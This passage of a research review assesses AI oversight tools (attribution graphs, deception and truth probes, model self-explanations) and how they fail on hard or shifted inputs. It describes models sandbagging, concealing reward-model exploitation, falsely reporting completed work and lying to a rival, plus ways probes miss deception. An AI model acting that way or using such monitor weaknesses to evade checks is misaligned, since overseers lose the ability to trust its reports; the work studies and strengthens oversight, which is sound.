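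Their scores for a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", give a rough check on the compounding argument. They compared the cross-layer transcoder with a simpler design that has a separate transcoder for each layer. Completeness was nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement score was 0.61 for the cross-layer version and 0.37 for the other, probably because the cross-layer version has shorter paths. On a different prompt, its paths averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the simpler design. If losses compound at each step, the replacement scores should be about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the measured scores. The match may be partly luck, since the path lengths come from another prompt, but it suggests that the loss per step is closer to 20% than 5%. At 20%, a ten-step chain would keep only 11%.

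Shorter paths could also misrepresent the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from the simpler design contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph collapses the repeated features into single ones, so it doesn't show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter graph is unfaithful if the original model does reinforce the features this way.

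Image models have the same problem. *DifFRACT* (2026) warns that small errors in each layer of an image generator can add up and change the picture substantially, so it tests the whole replacement model as well as its parts. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier stayed close to its original accuracy when transcoders replaced only late layers, but lost more accuracy when they replaced every layer at every position.

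### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also lists the kinds of prompt on which the method tends to fail. Several are hard in one of the senses that matter here:

- prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, partly because the researchers had not scaled up the software and partly because the graphs become too complicated
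- long chains of internal reasoning, where the losses compound
- obscure names or disguised language, for which the transcoder may never have learned features
- answers that depend on sentences or paragraphs of reasoning, because each graph explains only one output token

The third problem was severe when Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

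Other failures have little to do with difficulty. Copying an earlier word is one of the easiest things a language model does, as when it completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one but not why the model copied that word, because the method holds fixed the attention patterns that determine this.

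The method can also work well on questions the model cannot answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, the model replied that it could not find a record of him. The graph traced this reply to features for unfamiliar names and for being unable to answer, which recognition of a famous name would normally suppress. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name a sport instead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes another case, in which Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign of the calculation inside the model. The calculation could still have happened in the part of the model that the features miss. A question beyond a model's ability can lead to a simple guess, which may be easier to trace than a correct answer that took many steps.

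The tool can still work on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models (the systems that grade a model's answers during training) and to conceal this. Their transcoder was trained on ordinary text, including invented documents about these flaws, but not on conversations between a user and an assistant. A feature for the flaws was still active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the same 100 sentences outside a conversation. The model often added a rhyme about the task after writing a poem, and suppressing the features related to the flaws cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.

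Human effort is another limit. According to Anthropic, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, whereas modern models write reasoning that runs to thousands of words. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and Macar, 2025) proposes treating each written sentence as a single step and measuring how the sentences affect one another. The paper applies this method to a difficult maths problem and reports that the most influential sentences generally involve planning or managing uncertainty. The method makes long reasoning more manageable, but it does not explain the computation behind each sentence.

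### What later work has changed

Circuit tracing has become much easier to use. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have replicated and extended the method. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library that was used to train a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. It reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on that model and GPT-2. *Cross-Layer TopK* tests a new way of choosing which features are active and reports a replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902, which are 0.04 and 0.008 higher than the per-layer version's.

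These numbers do not show whether coverage falls on hard inputs. The *Cross-Layer TopK* scores are averages over 100 prompts from the same distribution as the transcoder's training data, and the choice of prompts can change such scores a lot. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that one replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, nearly twice the rate that Ameisen and colleagues found, but the paper used a different model and prompts from its own memory tasks. A better test would compare replacement scores on puzzles of increasing size that the model solves without writing out intermediate steps.

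Sparse features may also account for less of the computation in larger models. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used 30 million features and the error was still 21.7%. The models that overseers worry about in late 2026 are far more capable than Haiku, so high scores on GPT-2 are weak evidence about them.

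### Average inputs and worst cases

An older approach looks for one circuit that explains a whole task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), for example, found a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing text like "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to" with "Mary". The paper concluded that the model tells the names apart by detecting which one appears twice.

Researchers had mostly tested such circuits on average inputs. Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst ones. They kept the circuit running on the original sentence and replaced the signals from everything outside it with signals from a randomly chosen sentence of the same type. If the circuit does all the work, this should not affect the answer. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical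 and grows as they move apart. They tested a million pairs of sentences for each of three circuits:

| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a later year than the one in the sentence | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Name the next parameter in a description of a Python function | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Complete the sentence with the right name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The year circuit did best. Even in its ten worst cases, it gave the same top answer as the full model. The name circuit often failed when the sentence mentioned a kiss or a necklace. These sentences are no harder than the others, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects may activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The test was harsher than earlier ones because the paired sentences could differ in everything, including the place and the object, while the original pairs differed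 only in the names. This may explain some of the high average.

Small samples can easily miss failures like these. A random set of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none from the worst 1%. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that their method needs 1,049 independent samples to get an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution, and they expect the discrepancies to be worse on others.

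### A wrong circuit or a different one

When a circuit fails on a new input, the original explanation may have been wrong even for the familiar inputs, in which case researchers need a better explanation of those. The model may instead be using a different mechanism on the new input, which researchers then need to trace separately.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows how hard these can be to tell apart. It tested the name circuit on sentences in which both names appear twice. A model that works by spotting the repeated name should have no way to choose between them, but GPT-2 still preferred the right name about 89% of the time, and the circuit on its own was nearly perfect. Both problems therefore seem to be present. The repeated-name explanation does not account even for what the circuit does, and since the full model did worse than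 the circuit, something outside the circuit must also have affected the answer.

Attribution graphs reduce the second problem because researchers draw a new one for each prompt, but this makes the findings less general. Lindsey and colleagues present theirs as claims about specific examples, so researchers can infer little about a harder question from a clear graph for an easy one of the same type.

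### Low coverage as a warning

Researchers can calculate coverage for each input without knowing the right answer, which is an important advantage over many other measures of explanation quality. Ameisen and colleagues already use their scores to flag prompts that the method handles badly. An overseer could do the same and refuse to rely on graphs with low scores. If coverage does fall on hard inputs, the overseer could then detect at least some of those failures.

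*Circuit-Diff* (2026) offers some support for this, although it changed the model rather than the difficulty of the input. It altered a fact stored in a language model and kept using the transcoder from before the change. On prompts about the altered fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while scores on neighbouring facts barely changed. The completeness score fell by only about 0.06, so an overseer looking only at that score could easily have missed the problem. Training the transcoder further on general text from the altered model did not restore the replacement score.

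But a high replacement score is not enough to make a graph trustworthy. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons would get a perfect score, even though many of those neurons are hard to interpret. Features can also be mislabeled. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature was for sums that end in 5, when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They caught the mistake because they could check every pair of two-digit numbers, but they could not check every possible input for a feature related to refusing harmful requests.

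The scores also ignore whatever determines the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature for the correct option was active on B's text. It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so this gap does not count as an error.

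## Do probes keep working when tasks get harder or data changes?

Circuit tracing is meant to follow a whole computation, but a probe only has to detect one property, such as whether the model is lying. Probes therefore use little enough compute to run on every input, even for models whose computation nobody can trace. However, a probe is trained on labelled examples, and it may learn to detect the wrong property if those examples are all easy or all alike. Experiments from 2026 found that probes became much less accurate when tasks got harder within the same subject, and also when the topic, style or type of deception changed at the same difficulty. In most of these experiments, a probe trained on the new data did much better, so the information was still in the activations.

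### How to build a probe

A linear probe turns a list of activations $h$ into a probability:

$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over the training examples, and training finds the weights $w$ that best separate positive examples from negative ones. An overseer then chooses a threshold and flags every input that scores above it.

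Truth probes are usually trained on simple statements with known answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Deception is harder to label, because a false statement may be an honest mistake. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) instead label each example by the instruction the model received. They use *instruction pairs*, in which the same factual statement appears twice as the model's response, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They also drop the last five tokens, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the..." without the word that makes the sentence true or false. Across 2,000 probes, the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of training facts.

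A *contrast pair* is two copies of a question that differ only in the answer at the end, such as "True" in one and "False" in the other. The probe receives the activations from both copies.

Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true statements about cities from false ones almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Only probes in the middle layers handled both kinds of statement correctly. A near-perfect score on familiar statements was therefore poor evidence that the early-layer probes were tracking truth.

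### Harder questions

Two early studies were encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned "Bob". When checking sums, for example, Bob accepts only answers whose first digit is one too high, such as 34 + 12 = 56. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

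The best probe identified the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's mistaken labels and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions. It therefore recovered about three-quarters of the gap between the other two scores, even though both the difficulty and the model's honesty had changed. Recovery varied by subject, from 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in to 40% on science questions. When only the difficulty changed, from Alice's easy questions to her hard ones, performance fell only slightly.

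Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Untrained}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Untrained}}$$

If a model gets 50% of hard questions right without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, easy data recovers 80% of the gain from hard data. Recovery was usually between 70% and 100%. The main experiments put the training questions in the prompt, but linear probes trained on 160 questions gave similar results. Easy data could be the better choice when hard questions had twice as many wrong labels.

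The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, recovery was 74% when the examples in the prompt were eighth-grade questions and 57% when they were third-grade questions. These probes chose answers to multiple-choice questions rather than detecting lies. The experiments also needed reliable answer keys, so they could not cover questions that nobody can answer.

Poulis and colleagues tested difficulty more directly by adding steps. One task was to judge statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A model can check two cities separately, but it has to keep count when there are five. Probes trained and tested on two-city lists did almost perfectly. On five-city lists, a probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57, close to guessing, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82.

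The total loss was therefore about 0.4. Roughly 0.25 of it came from training on the easier task, and better training data could recover that part. The other loss of nearly 0.2 remained even with the right training data, so truth had become harder for any linear probe to read.

Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes did well on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", but a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The models may not have worked out the answers, in which case a probe could not find them. The false answers were wrong by at most 10, so a rough estimate was not enough to spot them, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could do the sums. This objection is weaker for the city lists, where the score of 0.82 shows that the model had much of the information. The harder statements were also longer, which could explain some of the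 drop in scores, and the models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies made questions harder in different ways. Mallen and colleagues used larger numbers in addition problems and smaller cities in geography questions but kept the steps the same, while Poulis and colleagues changed the steps. Probes may transfer well to questions that need rarer knowledge and badly to questions that need more intermediate results. If so, an overseer should worry more about probes failing when an agent does a long calculation than when it recalls an obscure fact.

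### New types of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested their probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses by Gemma 2 9B. A probe with standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using a small validation set, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose these probes by their scores on the test data. With many probes to choose from, some would do well by luck. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that overseers could achieve similar gains if they knew the type of deception in advance, but they often would not know it.

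The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The standard probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to convince the user of something false, but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on a test of whether models lie about known facts under pressure. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the second score to 0.697. Yet probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

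Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied why probes miss a signal that is present. A probe trained on role-play scenarios scored 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), while a probe trained on sandbagging scored 0.869. They then broke the activations down into their 100 main directions of variation. A probe trained on role-play could reach 0.832 on sandbagging using about 14 of these directions, so the original probe put too much weight on features specific to role-play.

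Finding those 14 directions required labelled examples of sandbagging, which an overseer facing a new type of deception would not have. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each direction and judge whether it was likely to generalise. This raised the score only to 0.662 on sandbagging, but from 0.706 to 0.881 on false reports about insider trading. The method is promising, though they tested it with one small model and one training set.

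Some probes do much worse than guessing. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on ordinary lies and tested them on cases in which a model falsely denies having hazardous knowledge. One probe had an AUROC of 0.13, so it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Another probe scored 0.95 after being trained on part of the same test set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the model had lied.

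### When two labels coincide

One way for a probe to end up backwards is for the training labels to fit two different properties. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival:

| Listener | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
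| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the secret bit and the expected answer are always the same. A probe trained only on these conversations could track either one, and testing it on more of them would not show which. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the expected answer ranks the secret bits backwards. Its AUROCs for the secret bit and the expected answer must add up to 1.

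Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. Probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when tested on rivals. Probes trained on conversations with both scored 1.000. A linear probe could therefore still read the truth perfectly, although the first result alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide it from the probe.

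The comparison is not entirely fair, because the mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, and some of those examples were labelled conversations with rivals. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt rather than a belief the model formed. The experiment also doesn't establish that coinciding labels caused the failures in other studies. Moustafa and colleagues explain the failures in their study differently, suggesting that models represent ordinary lies and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways.

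Mallen and colleagues had noticed the same ambiguity in their probes, which could have learned either the correct answer or whatever the model was about to output. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Jayabahu also found that probes trained on allies could read the true bit in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones. Choosing an earlier layer may therefore help, but tests on honest behaviour are not enough to confirm it. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes got every ally conversation right but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals instead.

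### Long inputs

Input length can cause a probe to fail even if the meaning of the harmful text does not change. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

A simple probe scores every token and takes the average, which dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score +5 each, all other tokens score −1 and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +0.5 and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 20,000 tokens, the average is −0.985 and the probe misses it.

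Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids dilution, but it gives a long prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false alarm and one of 100,000 tokens has a 63% chance. Kramár and colleagues tried several compromises, including one that takes the highest of the weighted averages over ten-token windows.

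The new designs helped with long prompts, but good performance across all the tests also required varied training data. The best probes classified prompts about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain scores to Gemini reduced errors further. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to evade detection.

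### Sparse features

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on sparse autoencoder features with plain probes on 113 classification tasks and found no consistent advantage for the sparse autoencoder probes. The paper also tested both kinds on changed data in eight tasks, for example by translating text into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Plain probes generally did better on the changed data, even though many sparse autoencoder features correspond to concepts that should mean the same thing in a new setting.

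Moustafa and colleagues compared plain and sparse probes for detecting deception in Gemma-2-27B. Both scored 0.67 on the game in which the model must convince the user of something false. On false denials of hazardous knowledge, plain probes scored 0.35 and sparse probes 0.31, so sparse features did not fix the reversal. Sparse features may still help a person understand what a probe is detecting.

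### Why a high AUROC can hide missed cases

Overseers need to know what share of bad cases they will catch (the *recall*) without flagging too many harmless ones (the *false-positive rate*). *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how far recall at a low false-positive rate can differ from AUROC. The researchers gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and added pressures such as corrupted files or notices from someone in authority. A language model then compared the agents' reports with records of what they had done. In one case, an agent ran out of email queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

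The researchers trained one probe to detect outright false claims, along with others for concealment and evasive wording. On real runs by Gemini agents, the false-claims probe had an AUROC of 0.979. Its recall depended heavily on the threshold:

| False positives allowed, per neutral turn | Recall, false claims | Recall, any deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

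Only 37 runs contained the false claims the first probe was meant to find, so these percentages correspond to 7, 21 and 37 runs. Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its activations. The results therefore show how well a model represents deception in a transcript it reads, and the deceiving agent's own activations may differ.

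A high AUROC is compatible with low recall because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many honest runs. Let $A$ be the AUROC and $r$ the recall at a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, with both rates measured per run. At any stricter threshold, recall is at most $r$, so the area above the curve is at least $\alpha(1-r)$. This gives a minimum recall:

$$1 - A \;\ge\; \alpha(1-r) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-A}{\alpha}$$

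An AUROC of 0.979 means that recall is at least 79% at a false-positive rate of 10%, and at least 58% at 5%. At false-positive rates of 2% or below, recall could be zero.

The low rates matter because deception may be rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 runs are deceptive, and a monitor catches 57% of them while flagging 2% of honest runs. It would catch about 6 deceptive runs and raise about 200 false alarms. The rates in the table are per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns across the models. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs, but the high AUROC suggests that false alarms cluster in far fewer runs.

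A change in the data creates a further problem, since it can move all the scores up or down while leaving their order the same. Suppose honest and deceptive runs both have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the deceptive average is 3 points higher. An overseer sets the threshold to flag 1% of honest runs, then moves to a new kind of task:

| Scores on the new task | AUROC | Honest runs flagged | Deceptive runs caught |
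|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| All 1 point lower | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |
| All 1 point higher | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |

Moustafa and colleagues found an extreme case of this. One simple probe had an AUROC of 0.62 on two test sets, but at the same threshold of 0.5, it caught 97% of the lies in one and none in the other.

Overseers can partly correct for this by moving the threshold. If deception is rare, they can run the probe on ordinary, unlabelled inputs of the new kind and set the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 1%. This controls the number of alarms but doesn't show how many deceptive runs the probe misses. Overseers also have to notice that the inputs have changed. A threshold based on easy, truthful examples may be wrong for hard, truthful ones, as Mallen and colleagues point out about a related detector that flags unusual activations.

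### Does varied training data solve the problem?

The main reply to these findings is that many of the probes had narrow training data, and there is good evidence for this. Mixed training took Jayabahu's probes from near 0 to 1.000, and Kramár and colleagues needed varied data to get a probe good enough for Gemini. Poulis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which truth probes generalised better after training on more than 40 datasets.

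But more variety does not always help. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture of all three, then compared them on four test sets at two layers. The mixture was never the best training set. This may be partly because each probe used 1,000 examples from the same dataset, so the mixture presumably had fewer of each type. The examples also probably varied in the wrong way. Conversations with rivals helped Jayabahu's probe because they separated the truth from the expected answer, whereas adding exaggerations to fabrications may leave a misleading correlation in place.

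Jayabahu's perfect score also came from testing the probe on the kinds of conversation it was trained on. When the model had to work out the secret bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both allies and rivals in the original game scored as low as 0.282. A probe retrained on the new version reached 1.000. The original probe's training data included plenty of deception, but not in a task with this extra step.

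Retraining a probe requires labelled examples of the new problem, and overseers may have none if a model has learned a type of deception that nobody has caught. For truth probes on tasks that nobody can check, they cannot get reliable labels at all. Instruction pairs might avoid this problem because their labels depend on the instruction, not the correct answer, so researchers could build them from unsolved questions. However, being told to deceive is different from lying. Jayabahu tested whether probes trained on instruction pairs could detect when a model had actually lied to a rival. They scored 0.607 and 0.080 in the only two tests with enough examples of both outcomes.

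Researchers can estimate how a probe will handle unforeseen cases by leaving whole categories out of its training data and then testing it on them. Kramár and colleagues did this with long prompts and known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). The estimate may still be too optimistic, because researchers can only test categories they have thought of.

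## Can models describe their own behaviour accurately on complex tasks?

An overseer who has no labels for training a probe can still ask the model why it gave an answer, or what it would do in another situation. Models' explanations of simple decisions help readers predict what the models will do next. But models have failed to predict even basic facts about their own longer outputs. No published experiment seems to compare self-explanations on easy and hard versions of the same task, so the evidence on how difficulty affects them is mostly indirect. That evidence also concerns explanations that play no part in producing the answer, unlike a chain of thought, which the model may depend on.

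### How a model adds 36 and 59

Circuit tracing showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One route estimates the size of the answer, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95.

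When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens to get 9. The researchers traced the sum again in the conversation where they asked for this explanation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but have to learn to do it "in their heads" without such examples. If so, the explanation would be the same whatever the model did internally. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same types of addition features in Llama 3.1 8B, so the internal method is not unique to Claude.

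However, the false explanation would predict the model's answers very well, because carrying the 1 gives the right answer to every sum, and so does the model's own method when it works. Most tests of self-explanations measure how well they predict behaviour, so an explanation can score highly even if it misdescribes the computation.

### Predicting the answers to altered questions

The usual test is *counterfactual simulation*. As *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it, someone sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to an altered question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of questions. In one dataset, the model decides whether a patient has heart disease, and the reader predicts its decision about a patient who differs in one or two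 respects, such as age. The readers were five language models, which made each prediction first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the readers' errors that the explanation removes:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the readers' accuracy. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, so the explanations removed about 35% of the readers' errors. Across all 18 models, the reduction in errors ranged from 11% to 37%.

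Some explanations misled readers, and in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that principle.

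Explanations improved with model size, but not consistently. The gain rose from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 36% for the largest (32 billion), but among the Claude 4.5 models it was 27% for Haiku, 34% for Sonnet and 28% for Opus. Mayne and colleagues note that earlier studies also disagree about whether larger models give better explanations. One found that they do, another found mixed results and a third found that their explanations are worse.

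### Do explanations help less on hard questions?

Mayne and colleagues did not sort their questions by difficulty, but they did ask the models how confident they were. Pooling all the models gives the following results, with the gain in the last column calculated from the others:

| Model's stated confidence | Model's accuracy | Readers' accuracy, without explanation | Readers' accuracy, with explanation | Gain |
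|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 57% | 67.4% | 79.4% | 37% |
| Medium | 58% | 68.6% | 78.8% | 32% |
| Low | 68% | 59.4% | 63.9% | 11% |

Explanations helped least when the models were unsure, but this is weak support for the pessimistic claim. The models were more accurate when they reported low confidence, so the low-confidence questions were not harder as measured by error rate. Models reported low confidence in only about 2% of cases. The difference between high and medium confidence is better established, at least for the proprietary models, all of which showed it. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised readers' accuracy by 17 percentage points at high confidence and 9 at medium.

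Comparing datasets doesn't settle the matter either. The gain was highest, at 43%, on diabetes questions, even though the models got only about 58% of them right, compared with about 71% of questions about a bank's marketing campaign. It was lowest, at 6%, on moral dilemmas, which have no right answers. Mayne and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in too many ways to support firm conclusions.

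A proper comparison would also have to allow for randomness. If a model answers the same question differently each time, no explanation can make it fully predictable. The researchers sampled answers repeatedly and estimated that a reader who always knew the most likely answer would have a gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were nearly equal, at 36% for Qwen and 35% for Gemma, but these were 46% and 38% of the possible gains. Models probably answer hard questions less consistently than easy ones, so without this correction, explanations could score worse on hard questions even if they were just as good.

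How much explanations help also depends on the reader's ability. The two strongest readers gained about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12, partly because the strong readers already made fewer errors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had both people and language models make predictions and recorded how difficult they found it. That difficulty is useful for overseers to know, but a model's behaviour can be hard to predict on a question that is easy for the model.

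Two further results from Mayne and colleagues are weak evidence that explanations get worse as tasks get harder. Explanations helped slightly less when the model had reasoned for longer, though the correlations were tiny (−0.02 to −0.06) and hard questions may also be harder for the reader. Explanations also helped less the more the altered question differed from the original, so an explanation of one decision may be a poor guide to the model's general policy. However, none of the questions was complex. Apart from the moral dilemmas, each gave the model eight to thirteen facts and asked for a yes or no.

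### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model's self-explanation might be useful only because any sensible explanation would be. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models have special knowledge of themselves by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on the same records of that behaviour.

Researchers asked models hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of their output would be if someone asked them to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, then tested how well each predicted Llama's behaviour on new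 kinds of prompt. They then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed.

| Model making the prediction | Accuracy on Llama's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%), even though that training included no new predictions.

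The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story or the length of their response. Training on these predictions also did not consistently help on other tests of self-knowledge that were less like the training data, including whether a model could coordinate with a copy of itself.

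Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict its own behaviour by working out its answer internally and then computing some property of it, such as the second character. This would explain the failures on long outputs, because a model can feasibly work out one word this way but cannot compose a whole review without writing it down. If this is right, self-prediction should fail when the behaviour takes more steps than the model can do internally. Models can probably do many more such steps now than in 2024, given how many questions GPT-6 Astra can answer without written reasoning. A model that is allowed to write could also draft the review and then report its sentiment. That would not be introspection, but it would be enough for an overseer who wanted only the prediction.

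### Is the advantage real, and does it matter?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to this kind of experiment because differences between two models, in their training data or in what they learn easily, could make a model better at predicting itself even if it has no access to its internal states.

Later results are mixed. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations produced a larger gain in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the gain from self-explanations, so most of what readers learned did not depend on the model explaining itself.

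*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour from mostly real conversations and found no advantage at all. In one case, a user's script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that returns a random whole number. Gemma 3 27B usually said that `randomNum(10, 2)` gives values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`. An AI agent ran thousands of investigations like this, producing questions of the form "would this edit have changed your behaviour?" with known answers.

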